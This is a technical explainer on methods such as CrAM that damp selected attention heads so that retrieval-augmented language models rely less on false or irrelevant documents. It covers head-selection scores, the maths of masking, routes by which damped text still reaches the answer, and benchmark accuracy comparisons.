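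The heads at the bottom of the ranking must therefore do something useful when they attend to the false document, or at least something that the edit disrupts. If the chosen number was 894, CrAM edited all but 130 heads, and the calibration set was more useful for finding heads to leave alone than heads to damp. The importance of leaving some heads unedited seems to depend on the model. Editing every head lowered Llama2-13B's score on TriviaQA, a trivia question set, by only 0.4 points.

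The flat middle of the chart also suggests that one or two hundred heads might work nearly as well as 559 or 894. But the validation step selects only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor the smaller number when accuracy is about equal. Preferring the smaller number would be a sensible tie-break, because each additional head is one more that loses access to a good document whenever the rater scores that document poorly.

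### What the search costs

Llama3-8B requires one unedited run and 1,024 edited runs per example, so 100 examples require 102,500 runs before validation begins. Deng and colleagues report that the search takes under 43 minutes on a single A40, an NVIDIA data-centre graphics processor.

The 43-minute figure assumes 10 examples for the ranking and 75 for validation, but the main experiments used 100 for each. With 100 examples, the ranking would take ten times as long, and validating the same head counts would take a third longer. The full search should therefore take between one and a little over seven hours on the same hardware, depending on how the 43 minutes divide between the two stages. That is still reasonable because an operator runs the search once per model and reuses the result for every question, though the labelled examples may be harder to get than the computing time.

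### The intrusion score

Irrelevant text doesn't support any particular wrong answer, so CrAM's indirect effect can't be measured for it. Kukreja and colleagues instead measure how much each head supports the right answer with and without an irrelevant passage before the question.

They measure support by direct logit attribution. Every token in the vocabulary has a direction in the space of the model's running vector, and the model's preference for a token increases as the vector moves in that direction. The attribution is the dot product of a head's write $o_h$ with the direction $u_g$ of the correct answer $g$:

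$$D_h(g) = o_h \cdot u_g$$

A positive value means that the write points towards the correct answer. The intrusion score combines the fall in this support with the head's attention to the irrelevant passage:

$$s_{\text{int}}(h) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_h^{(i)} \max\left(0,\; D_h^{\text{clean},i}(g_i) - D_h^{\text{irr},i}(g_i)\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of example pairs, and $a_h^{(i)}$ is the total attention that head $h$ gives to the irrelevant passage from the last position of the prompt. "Clean" marks the run with the question alone, and "irr" marks the run with the passage added.

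Suppose the question is "The capital of Germany is" and the passage is "Computers are useful." A head that gives 0.4 of its attention to the passage, and whose support for "Berlin" falls from 1.5 to 1.0, scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. A head with the same fall in support but only 0.02 of its attention on the passage scores 0.01. A head that attends heavily to the passage scores 0 if its support for "Berlin" rises.

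The score takes much less compute than an indirect effect, because two runs per example are enough to score every head, while CrAM needs 1,025. But the score shows only that a head attends to the passage and also loses support for the right answer, not that one causes the other. The head may lose support for an unrelated reason, for instance because an earlier layer passed it a poorer version of the question. Kukreja and colleagues state that the attribution measures the direction of a write, not a causal effect.

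They therefore checked the top twenty heads by intervention. They left the irrelevant passage in place and replaced these heads' outputs at the last position with their outputs from the clean run. In Llama-3.1-8B with a short passage, this undid 24.2% of the fall in the right answer's logit, compared with 1.9% for twenty random heads and 7.3% for twenty heads with similar intrusion scores. In GPT-2 XL, the corresponding figures were 93.0%, 4.7% and 40.4%. The highest-scoring heads clearly affect the answer, although the edit requires a clean run, which would not be available in practice.

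Setting negative terms to zero also has a drawback. A head can rank too high just because its output varies a lot. If a head's support for the right answer falls by 0.4 on half of the examples and rises by 0.4 on the other half, its average change is zero, but its intrusion score is positive. CrAM's signed average doesn't have this problem.

Kukreja and colleagues computed the score on five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and the older GPT-2 XL. All are base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The discovery examples are short factual prompts about, for example, a country's capital or language, or the instrument a musician plays. Half of the pairs use an irrelevant sentence of about 12 tokens, and half a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens. A filter rejected any paragraph that contained the subject, the answer or a word close in meaning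 to the answer.

For each example, the researchers chose the irrelevant sentence that did the most damage, which makes the effect easier to study but larger than it would be with typical text. When they chose sentences at random, the damage was smaller but the overall pattern across components stayed the same.

### Ten heads or twenty

For practical use, Kukreja and colleagues propose damping only about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total. They rank heads by intrusion score, but some of the high-ranking heads also rank high as retrieval heads. They exclude these because damping them would make it harder for the model to use good text. A head's retrieval score is its attention to the answer in a helpful passage multiplied by how strongly it then writes that answer.

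On four question-answering and arithmetic tasks, damping the ten heads restored an average of 56.9% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. Damping the top twenty heads of the unfiltered ranking restored only 30.5%. The larger set includes retrieval heads, which the smaller set excludes, so the difference could come from the number of heads, the exclusion of retrieval heads, or both.

Measurements on the short factual prompts showed the opposite pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, with a short irrelevant passage, damping ten heads from the filtered ranking barely raised the right answer's logit, by 0.009. Damping twenty filtered heads raised it by 0.054, and damping the unfiltered top twenty, including retrieval heads, raised it by 0.149. Someone who used these prompts to pick the number of heads would choose twenty unfiltered heads and then get the worse result on the four tasks. CrAM instead sets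 the number by accuracy on validation questions, which seems sensible given these results, provided that the questions resemble those the system will face.

Kukreja and colleagues also tried a softer way of avoiding retrieval heads, which subtracts a penalty from each head's rank score:

$$s_{\text{sel}}(h) = z(s_{\text{int}}(h)) - \alpha \, z(s_{\text{ret}}(h))$$

The function $z$ puts the intrusion score and the retrieval score on a common scale, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With ten heads and a short irrelevant passage, Llama, Mistral and Pythia did best with no penalty, while Qwen did best with $\alpha = 0.5$. This comparison measured only the right answer's logit and, again, not accuracy. The researchers say their experiments do not establish a minimal set of heads.

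### Ranking heads by task performance

PASTA, an earlier method described in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023), does not use internal measures. The user marks an important part of the prompt, such as an instruction that the model keeps overlooking, and PASTA reduces certain heads' attention to the rest of the prompt. This is in effect the reverse of damping, because the user marks the text to keep instead of the text to distrust.

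Zhang and colleagues choose the heads with a procedure they call model profiling. They steer one head at a time, measure how well the model performs a task on a small sample of examples, and rank the heads by the result. They do this for several tasks and can keep the heads that rank near the top on all of them. This favours heads that are useful in general over heads that suit one set of questions.

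Task performance is closer to what a user wants than the probability of one wrong answer, but it is less sensitive to differences between single heads. If editing a head lowers the wrong answer's probability from 0.70 to 0.55, CrAM records an effect of 0.15, but the model still gives the wrong answer and its accuracy doesn't change. On a sample of 100 questions, accuracy can change only in steps of one percentage point, so hundreds of heads could tie. CrAM avoids these ties by using probabilities to rank the heads and accuracy to decide how many to edit.

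### Heads that work together

All three rankings score each head separately, and the top-ranked heads are then combined. This may be unreliable, because there are good reasons to think the heads' effects don't add up.

Testing heads one at a time can understate their combined effect when they are redundant. Suppose two heads each add 3 points to the logit of "Google" relative to "Apple", and the rest of the model gives "Apple" a 1-point lead. "Google" then leads by 5 points, which gives it a probability of 0.993 if no other answer is possible. Removing one head cuts the lead to 2 points and the probability to 0.881, so each head has an indirect effect of about 0.11. Removing both leaves "Google" 1 point behind, with a probability of 0.269. The joint effect is 0.72, more than three times the sum of the separate effects.

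Routes through the model can also be redundant. When Kukreja and colleagues replaced the last-position outputs of all heads in the middle third of the layers with those from a clean run, four of the five models recovered 41–90% of the logit the right answer had lost. Blocking the same heads from attending to the irrelevant passage from the last position raised the logit by at most 0.17. One explanation is that other heads had already copied material from the passage into later positions, where the middle heads could still attend to it. CrAM blocks the chosen heads from attending to a passage from any position, which closes more of these routes, but when it tests one head, the other 1,023 can still carry the same material.

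Other parts of a model can also change their behaviour in response to an edit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this *The Hydra Effect*. They removed the output of one attention layer during factual recall and found that another attention layer compensated for part of the loss. Late feed-forward layers, which normally suppress the model's leading answer, also suppressed it less when an earlier layer stopped supporting it. This compensation appeared even when the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off parts of a network at random during training and so might be expected to encourage backups.

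Compensation can make an important head look unimportant. Suppose head A carries "Google" and head B starts to carry it only when A stops. Both heads get an indirect effect of zero, because B takes over when A is edited and is inactive otherwise, but editing them together would remove the wrong answer. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, and a model may compensate less when one head stops attending to one document. Still, compensation could help explain why CrAM works well when it edits hundreds of heads, since a large set is more likely to include backup heads like B.

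CrAM tests heads in combination during validation, but it tries only a few sets, and every larger set contains all the heads of the smaller ones. A pair such as A and B, with effects near zero, gets into the set only if the cut-off falls below both effects. Testing every possible set is infeasible because there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose just ten heads from 1,024.

Yan and colleagues developed a way to search directly for a good set of heads. They first confirmed that the effect of editing several heads together is not simply the sum of their separate effects. They edited pairs of heads in layers 6, 8 and 9 of GPT2-small and compared each pair's combined effect with the sum of the two separate effects. The combined effect was larger than the sum for some pairs and smaller for others.

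Their method gives each head a dial $m_i$ between 0 (no edit) and 1 (full edit). They turn all the dials a little at a time in whichever direction increases the joint effect, which gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, makes efficient. A penalty keeps the set small:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i (1 - m_i)$$

The left-hand sum grows with every head that the method edits, so it pushes dials towards 0. The right-hand sum is largest when dials are at 0.5 and zero when they are at 0 or 1, so it pushes each dial towards one of those two values, making it clear whether to edit that head. Yan and colleagues gradually raise both penalties and stop when few enough dials remain above 0.5.

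They tested the method on gender bias. In the prompt "The technician told the customer that she", a biased model tends to interpret "she" as the customer. The edit replaces the chosen heads' attention weights with the weights from the same prompt when "she" is changed to "he". The score is the relative change in how strongly the model favours the continuation that goes against the stereotype, so 0.20 means a 20% increase. The table compares their joint search with one-at-a-time ranking and with the best of 1,000 random sets, on two collections of such prompts.

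| Model and prompts | Share of heads edited | Best random set | One at a time | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-xl, WinoGender | 10% | 0.047 | 0.155 | 0.159 |
| GPT2-xl, WinoGender | 40% | 0.098 | 0.188 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WinoGender | 10% | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WinoGender | 40% | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoGender | 10% | 0.326 | 0.450 | 0.366 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoGender | 40% | 0.418 | 0.366 | 2.449 |
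| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoBias | 10% | 0.322 | 0.279 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoBias | 40% | 0.351 | 0.415 | 2.747 |

In GPT2-xl and Qwen3-1.7B, joint search is only 2–3% better than ranking heads one at a time with 10% of the heads, but 13–14% better with 40%. If the same holds for false documents, the gap should be small for a ten-head edit and larger for CrAM, which edits hundreds of heads.

Llama-3.2-1B is the model in the table most closely related to those that Deng and colleagues used, and its results are much less orderly. On WinoGender, one-at-a-time ranking beats the other methods with 10% of the heads, then does worse as more are added. On WinoBias, it does worse than the best random set at 10%. The very large scores for joint search need some caution because the score is a ratio with no upper limit, and it can rise sharply when a probability in the denominator becomes small. Still,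 these rows make it hard to be confident that heads' separate effects are a safe guide to their combined effect.

Joint search was also faster than ranking on all but the smallest models, since it doesn't need a separate run for every head. For Llama-3.2-1B on WinoGender, joint search took 1.9 minutes and ranking took 10.3 minutes. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds the head that helps most given those already chosen, found slightly better sets than joint search on the smaller GPT-2 models. But it took nearly six hours on GPT2-medium, while joint search took under two minutes.

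The same approach would fit CrAM with few changes. The search would choose how much of each head's attention to the false document to remove, with the aim of minimising the wrong answer's probability. The main danger is overfitting, because a search that adjusts 1,024 values together can fit the quirks of 100 calibration questions far more easily than a ranking can. Yan and colleagues also score their sets of heads on the same quantity that the search maximises. A fair comparison for damping would therefore need separate test questions, like those in the CrAM experiments.

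## How attention to a span is reduced

With the heads chosen, CrAM changes their attention weights each time the model processes a prompt.

### Multiplying and rescaling

Let $\alpha_p$ be a chosen head's attention weight on position $p$, and let $\bar{s}_p$ be the normalised credibility score of the token there. Deng and colleagues multiply the two, then divide by the total so that the new weights again sum to one:

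$$\alpha_p^* = \frac{\bar{s}_p \, \alpha_p}{\sum_j \bar{s}_j \, \alpha_j}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to a false document, 0.3 to a good one and 0.2 to the rest of the prompt. If the false document scores 0 and everything else scores 1, multiplying each weight by its score gives 0, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing these products by their sum, 0.5, gives new weights of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. If the false document scores 0.2 instead, the products are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new weights are about 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33. In both cases, the weights of the good document and the rest of the prompt stay in a ratio of 3 to 2.

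A programmer can get the same result by changing the scores that go into the softmax. If $z_p$ is the scaled match between the query and the key at position $p$, the attention weight is proportional to $e^{z_p}$, and

$$\bar{s}_p \, e^{z_p} = e^{z_p + \ln \bar{s}_p}$$

Multiplying an attention weight by the credibility score and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 is the same as adding the score's natural logarithm to the corresponding logit before the softmax. A credibility score of 1 adds nothing, and a score of 0.2 subtracts about 1.61. As the score approaches 0, its logarithm falls without limit and the weight goes to zero, so a score of 0 acts as a mask, like the one that stops a token from attending to later tokens. The logarithmic form is convenient because some fast attention software never stores the full table of weights but does accept a mask of values to add before the softmax.

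Partial scores do least in the heads that concentrate most on the false document. If a head gives the document a share $a$ of its attention, the document scores $s$, and everything else scores 1, the new share is

$$a' = \frac{s\,a}{1 - a + s\,a}$$

| Share before the edit | Score 0.5 | Score 0.2 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0 |
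| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0 |

This weakness doesn't appear when a prompt contains one false document, because min-max normalisation always gives the lowest-scoring document 0. With two false documents it can return. Suppose a rater gives them 2 and 4, and every good document 10. The normalised scores are 0, 0.25 and 1. A head that gave each false document 0.4 of its attention, and the remaining 0.2 to everything else, now gives the false documents 0 and 0.33. Some of the attention taken from the first has gone to the second, which loses less than a fifth of its original share.

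Attention edits can also target layers instead of heads. In *Making RALM Robust to Irrelevant Contexts via Layer Knowledge Guided Attention*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate how relevant each retrieved passage is and use the estimates to guide attention layer by layer.

### Removal and amplification

A mask does more than hide the false document. A head's write is a sum over positions, so it splits into a part $P$ from the masked span and a part $U$ from everything else. If $a$ is the head's total attention to the span, the mask deletes $P$ and divides all the remaining weights by $1 - a$. The write changes from $P + U$ to $U/(1-a)$, a difference of

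$$-P + \frac{a}{1-a}\,U$$

Removing the span's content from a head's output strengthens the rest of that output. If the span received a fraction $a = 0.1$ of the head's attention, the rest grows by 11%. At $a = 0.5$ it doubles, and at $a = 0.9$ it becomes ten times as large. These figures hold if the head's inputs stay the same, but when the method edits many heads at once, changes in early layers also alter the inputs to later heads.

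In the earlier four-token example, the mask on "Google" removed its 2.44 points and raised the support for "Apple" from 0.90 to 2.30. Support for "Apple" rose only because the mask amplified the head's existing attention to that token. If the head had also been attending to a misleading word in the question, the mask would have strengthened that word's influence by the same factor.

Damping with a score above 0 moves the write in the same direction, but less far:

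$$\left(1 - \frac{a'}{a}\right)\left(-P + \frac{a}{1-a}\,U\right)$$

The factor in front is the fraction of the head's attention to the span that the edit removes. In the worked example, a score of 0.2 cut that attention from 0.5 to 0.17, so the write makes two-thirds of the change a full mask would.

Kukreja and colleagues tested removal and amplification separately in five base models, using irrelevant text. In each model they excluded the forty heads with the highest retrieval scores, then edited twenty heads with high intrusion scores. They compared four edits to the heads' writes at the last position: only deleting $P$, only strengthening $U$, doing both (the mask), and strengthening the whole write, including $P$, by the same factor. The table gives the average change in the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability. A change of +0.01 means the answer became about 1% more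 probable.

| Model and passage | Remove $P$ | Amplify $U$ | Both (mask) | Amplify $P$ and $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, short | +0.004 | +0.002 | +0.006 | +0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long | −0.018 | −0.002 | −0.022 | −0.033 |
| Mistral-7B, short | −0.003 | +0.014 | +0.011 | +0.017 |
| Mistral-7B, long | −0.016 | +0.029 | +0.017 | +0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, short | −0.013 | +0.012 | +0.002 | −0.086 |
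| Qwen2.5-7B, long | −0.064 | +0.035 | −0.016 | −0.831 |
| Pythia-6.9B, short | +0.026 | +0.008 | +0.032 | −2.277 |
| Pythia-6.9B, long | +0.051 | +0.013 | +0.064 | −5.107 |
| GPT-2 XL, short | +0.044 | +0.043 | +0.080 | +0.017 |
| GPT-2 XL, long | +0.156 | +0.139 | +0.277 | −0.281 |

The mask clearly made the right answer more probable in Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL, with both the short and the long passage. The largest gain was in GPT-2 XL with the long passage, where the right answer became about 32% more probable. In Llama, the gain with the short passage was too small to distinguish from zero, and with the long passage the mask made the right answer about 2% less probable. Qwen showed no clear change with either passage.

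Because averages can hide variation between questions, Kukreja and colleagues also counted the facts for which the mask made both the right answer more probable and a word from the irrelevant passage less probable. With the long passage, the mask had both effects for 80% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, but only 41% in Llama and 28% in Qwen.

The mask also worked for different reasons in different models. Removing the passage's content accounted for most of the benefit in Pythia, while removal and amplification contributed about equally in GPT-2 XL. In Mistral, removal made the right answer slightly less likely, and all of the benefit came from amplification. Amplifying everything these heads write, including irrelevant content, helped Mistral even more than the mask did, so the mask seems to have helped mainly by strengthening the heads, and little by keeping irrelevant text out. The same treatment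 greatly harmed Pythia, where the average change of −5.107 is equivalent to dividing the right answer's probability by about 165.

Removal affected the words of the irrelevant passage more consistently. It lowered the logit of the most strongly supported of these words by 0.01 to 0.57 in all ten rows of the table, while amplifying $U$ changed it by at most 0.08.

Irrelevant text harms the right answer indirectly, which helps explain these results. With the short passage, the part of the edited heads' output that came from the passage changed the right answer's logit by only −0.04 to +0.07. Nearly all of the lost support came from the rest of their output. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the heads' combined support for the right answer fell by 2.95, and the passage's content accounted for only 0.04 of that.

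Part of this loss occurs whenever a prompt gets longer, because the softmax divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens. Any added text, even meaningless filler, reduces the attention on the question, and amplification restores it. The irrelevant passage weakened the heads' support for the right answer more than neutral filler of the same length did in only two of the ten cases, Qwen and GPT-2 XL with the long passage.

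Removal should matter more for false text than for irrelevant text, because a false document names a wrong answer and a copying head's $P$ points towards that answer. This is an inference, since Deng and colleagues measured only the combined effect of the two changes.

### Every position or only the last

CrAM edits the chosen heads' attention from every position in the prompt, whereas the edit that Kukreja and colleagues propose changes attention only from the last position.

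For example, suppose the prompt contains the false article about Google and ends with "Who developed the iPhone? Answer:". At the word "iPhone", a head may attend to the article and write "Google" into that word's running vector. At the last position, another head can then attend to "iPhone" and pick up "Google". An edit at the last position doesn't affect either step, because "iPhone" is in the question, not the low-credibility span. CrAM blocks the first step if it has chosen the head that attends to the article.

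CrAM's formula also applies to the tokens inside the false document. With a score of 0, these tokens cannot use the chosen heads to attend to one another, or even to themselves. This can disrupt copying by heads that CrAM hasn't edited. If CrAM has chosen the earlier of the two heads that carry out induction, that head no longer passes information about the preceding words to the position of "Google" in the false article, so the later, unedited head may fail to find "Google".

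An edit at the last position has to be repeated at every step of generation, because each new token becomes the last position. If the edit covered only the end of the prompt, the chosen heads could attend to the false document again from the second token of the answer onward.

No study seems to have directly compared the two kinds of damping on the same heads. The closest is by Kukreja and colleagues, who set the outputs of eight copying heads to zero, either at every position or only at the last one. With an irrelevant passage in the prompt, the right answer's logit changed by −0.034 and −0.035 respectively in Llama, by −0.005 and −0.010 in Mistral, and by −0.085 and −0.052 in Qwen. Zeroing the other positions as well therefore added little in Llama and Mistral and somewhat more in Qwen. But zeroing only eight heads leaves open most of the routes by which information can pass through the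 question's tokens, so the choice of positions could matter more for CrAM, which edits hundreds of heads.

### Damping a span or removing a head

A less selective option is to switch a head off by setting its output to zero. This changes the write by $-P - U$, so the model loses what the head takes from the question and the good documents as well as from the false one.

In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) remove attention heads to reduce confident errors on multiple-choice questions. They attach an adjustable gate to each head's output and train the gates, typically on fewer than 50 questions. This identifies heads that support confident wrong answers and heads that contribute nothing to confident right ones. They then set the outputs of some of these heads, usually six to eight, to zero for every question. They report that the model maintains its accuracy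 and that its confidence matches its accuracy better than before.

Removing heads is easier to deploy than damping them because it requires no credibility scores or document boundaries. But the heads stay off even when every document is credible or the prompt contains no documents, whereas masking a span affects only prompts that contain that span.

On a question with no added text, removing the eight copying heads by setting their outputs to zero changed the right answer's logit by between −0.076 and +0.027, depending on the model. Masking changed nothing, because there was no added text to mask. With an irrelevant passage in front of the question, removing the heads in Pythia lowered the right answer's logit by 0.114, but masking their attention to the passage raised it by 0.105, so these heads were evidently doing something useful with the question. Masking also did better than removal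 in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, by smaller amounts, and slightly worse in GPT-2 XL.

Removing heads' outputs entirely can work where partial adjustments fail. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, studied a different behaviour, compliance with jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model do something it would normally refuse. They first tried adding a bias to selected heads' attention scores before the softmax, and multiplying the heads' outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2. Both adjustments had weak and inconsistent effects, even on heads that had proved important when removed. Setting the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero reduced compliance much more, and left the model's behaviour on harmless requests close to normal.

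This is a reason for caution about partial damping, because adding the logarithm of a credibility score also biases the attention scores. But Kukreja and colleagues found that the right answer's logit gradually recovered as they moved the outputs of intrusion heads from their values with an irrelevant passage toward their values without one.

The two results may differ partly because one measured logits, which can change slightly, and the other measured whether the model complied with a request, which is all or nothing. For example, if "Google" leads "Apple" by 2 points and a full edit would shift the balance by 3 points toward "Apple", half of that shift leaves "Google" ahead by 0.5 points. A model that always picks the most probable answer would still output "Google". If this explanation is right, partial damping changes the model's internal state, but often not enough to change its answer.

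For CrAM, the weakness of partial edits mainly concerns documents with middling scores, since the lowest-scoring document always gets a full mask.

### How damped text still reaches the answer

Even a complete mask on the chosen heads doesn't isolate the model from a false document. Information from the document can still reach the last position through heads the method doesn't change, through other tokens, or through both. The table shows which of these routes each edit blocks when the false document scores 0.

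| Route from the false document to the answer | Mask at the last position | Mask at every position |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen head attends to the document from the last position | Closed | Closed |
| A chosen head copies from the document into a question token, and another head attends to that token | Open | Closed |
| An unedited head attends to the document from the last position | Open | Open |
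| An unedited head copies from the document into a question token, and a chosen head attends to that token | Open | Open |

Amplification makes the route in the last row a bigger problem. A chosen head that can no longer attend to the false document attends more to the question. If an unedited head has already copied "Google" into the question's tokens, the chosen head carries more of that information to the answer. It would carry twice as much if half of its attention had been on the false document before the edit.

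The earlier experiment by Kukreja and colleagues on the middle third of the layers suggests how much of a passage's effect can remain after attention to it is masked. In Llama-3.1-8B, the short irrelevant passage lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45. Restoring the middle heads' clean outputs recovered 61% of that loss, or about 0.88, whereas masking their attention to the passage never raised the logit by more than 0.17 in any model.

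Restoring the outputs did not help in Qwen. The short passage raised the logit of the right answer, so there was no loss to recover. With the long passage, the estimated recovery was −6% (95% confidence interval: −56% to 17%).

Restoring a head's output corrects every error in it, including those that reached the head from earlier layers. Masking corrects only errors that come from the head's own attention to the passage. The gap between the two results therefore reflects changes already present in the head's other inputs, such as the vectors of the question's tokens and of the last position. The gap is not a pure measure of copied content, because even meaningless added text would change the question's vectors somewhat.

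Kukreja and colleagues also tested where in the model the damage appears by restoring the outputs of both the attention heads and the feed-forward layers at the last position, one third of the model at a time. In the models other than Qwen, restoring the first third recovered at most 12% of the loss, and restoring the middle third recovered 56–74%. Little of the damage therefore comes from what the early layers do at the last position. This fits an account in which early layers alter the question's tokens and middle layers bring the result to the last position. Restoring the final third recovered 69–115%, but its outputs are so close to the prediction that restoring them is almost the same as pasting in the original answer.

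Copying heads might write material from the passage into the last position and thereby change what the intrusion heads attend to. To test this indirect route, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the copying heads' contribution to the intrusion heads' queries with its value from a run without the passage. The log probability of the right answer barely changed, by between −0.005 and +0.001. Replacing the information available to the intrusion heads at the passage's positions with neutral filler had a larger effect and helped Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL, so direct attention to the passage does matter in those three models. The test did not cover the indirect route through the question's tokens, which remains the more plausible explanation for the gap between restoring and masking the middle heads.

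When a model writes out its reasoning, a false claim can also reach the answer through the model's own sentences, which become part of the text it reads. If an unedited head leads the model to write "According to the article, Google developed the iPhone", that sentence is outside the false document and has no low credibility score. The chosen heads can then attend to it without damping for the rest of the answer.

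Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, provide indirect evidence that this route could be important. They studied 20 solutions to mathematics problems by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In one test they masked all later attention to a single sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The sentences in between stayed as the model had written them, so the test captured only the sentence's direct influence. In another test they had the model regenerate the rest of the solution from that point many times, which also captured the sentence's influence through the sentences that followed.

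The two measures agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Random variation between the rewritten solutions explains some of the disagreement, and Bogdan and colleagues caution that masking may push a model into states that never occur in normal use. Still, a sentence's direct influence seems to predict its total influence poorly. Masking a false document late in a solution would not undo what the model had already written because of it.

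Masking every head at every position from the start would block every route out of the false document, because no token outside it could attend to it in any layer. By CrAM's formula, the result should be the same as deleting the document, except that later tokens keep their original position numbers.

Deng and colleagues masked the false document in all heads, and two of their three models behaved roughly as expected. On Natural Questions, Qwen1.5-7B answered 27.2% of the questions exactly right with the mask and 27.6% when the document was left out of the prompt. The figures for Llama2-13B were 29.5% and 28.9%. On TriviaQA, both models scored 3 to 5 percentage points lower with the mask than without the document.

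Llama3-8B did much worse with the mask on both collections, scoring 22.4% instead of 33.1% on Natural Questions and 51.5% instead of 64.3% on TriviaQA. It can reach the higher scores without the false document, so the drop looks like damage from the edit itself. A gap in the position numbers as long as one short news item seems too small to explain it. The code may differ from the published formula in a way that affects Llama3 most, for example in which tokens it counts as part of a document. Anyone who plans to use CrAM with this model should check that before relying on the accuracy figures.

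## Accuracy on new questions from the same datasets

Deng and colleagues tested CrAM on 1,000 new questions from each of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the datasets that also supplied the calibration questions.

A retriever searched Wikipedia for candidate passages, a second program re-ranked them, and the top four went into the prompt. GPT-3.5 wrote three false news items per question, all supporting the same wrong answer. The researchers put one, two or three of these directly into the prompt instead of adding them to the searched collection. Every prompt therefore contained a known number of false items, but the test does not measure how often a real retriever would select one.

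The three models, Qwen1.5-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B, date from 2023 and 2024. They are small by current standards, so comparisons between methods on the same model are more useful than the absolute scores.

### One false item among five documents

Deng and colleagues compared CrAM with three main alternatives. Ordinary RAG gives the model the documents without scores. The score-in-prompt method adds each document's credibility score to the prompt, with an explanation that a higher score means a more credible text. Exclusion deletes documents that score below a threshold. Deng and colleagues ran exclusion only with GPT-3.5's ratings, because with ideal labels it would delete the false document.

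The table gives exact match (EM) with four Wikipedia passages and one false item.

| Model and questions | Ordinary RAG | Score in prompt, ideal | CrAM, ideal | Score in prompt, GPT | Exclusion, GPT | CrAM, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B, Natural Questions | 10.5 | 12.2 | 29.1 | 12.5 | 21.6 | 23.1 |
| Llama2-13B, Natural Questions | 11.9 | 12.5 | 33.6 | 11.2 | 23.7 | 25.1 |
| Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | 16.0 | 29.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 26.6 | 30.7 |
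| Qwen1.5-7B, TriviaQA | 25.0 | 27.4 | 52.9 | 29.7 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama2-13B, TriviaQA | 28.0 | 23.1 | 59.9 | 20.5 | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 36.8 | 53.5 | 64.4 | 49.5 | 57.7 | 62.2 |

CrAM beat ordinary RAG by 18.6 to 31.9 percentage points with ideal labels and by 12.6 to 28.2 points with GPT ratings. The paper's headline claim of an improvement of "over 20%" refers to percentage points. It holds in five of the six rows with ideal labels and three of the six with GPT ratings.

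These gains matter in practice because a single false document made ordinary RAG score below the same model with no documents in five of the six rows. Llama2-13B correctly answered 50.4% of the TriviaQA questions from memory but only 28.0% with the five documents. CrAM with GPT ratings raised that to 56.2%. It beat the no-document score in every row, as did exclusion.

Writing the scores into the prompt helped Llama3-8B a lot and the other two models very little. Llama2-13B did worse on TriviaQA with the scores than without them. Unlike CrAM, this baseline works only if the model can follow an instruction to weigh documents by a number, so it should get stronger as models improve.

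Replacing ideal labels with GPT ratings lowered CrAM's scores by 6.0 to 8.5 points on Natural Questions but only 0.8 to 3.7 on TriviaQA. GPT-3.5 may rate the TriviaQA documents more accurately because it learned more of the facts behind those questions. This is a guess, because the published accuracy of the ratings isn't broken down by dataset.

Deng and colleagues also increased the number of false items from one to three while keeping the four Wikipedia passages. CrAM remained more accurate than the competing methods with both kinds of score, and its accuracy fell less with each added item. One would expect this with ideal labels, since every false item gets a normalised score of 0 however many there are.

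The gaps between CrAM and ordinary RAG are far too large to be due to chance, but the gaps between CrAM and exclusion are only 1.4 to 4.5 points. If two equally good methods differed on 100 of the 1,000 questions, with one right and the other wrong, chance would produce a gap of up to about 2 points either way in 95% of such tests. By that standard, the three smallest leads over exclusion (1.4, 1.5 and 1.8 points) could be noise, and the two largest, both with Llama3-8B, probably aren't. All six leads favour CrAM, which is some further evidence that it is better, although the three models answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent.

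### The right answer inside the false document

In this experiment, CrAM with ideal labels and a false item in the prompt beat ordinary RAG with only the four Wikipedia passages in four of the six rows. For Llama2-13B on Natural Questions, CrAM scored 33.6% and ordinary RAG scored 28.9%. This looks too good, because a defence against misinformation should at best restore the accuracy the model had without the misinformation.

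The false items often revealed the right answer by denying it, because GPT-3.5 had to argue for the wrong answer "rather than" the right one. For example, an article claiming that Google, not Apple, developed the iPhone contains the word "Apple". CrAM leaves some heads unedited, so the name can still influence the model's answer through those heads.

Deng and colleagues suspected this, so they replaced the right answer with "xxx" wherever it appeared in a false item and repeated the test with ideal labels. The next table compares the results with those from the four Wikipedia passages alone and from the variant of CrAM that masks the false item in every head.

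| Model and questions | Four good passages alone | Mask in all heads | CrAM, answer named | CrAM, answer blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B, Natural Questions | 27.6 | 27.2 | 29.1 | 25.9 |
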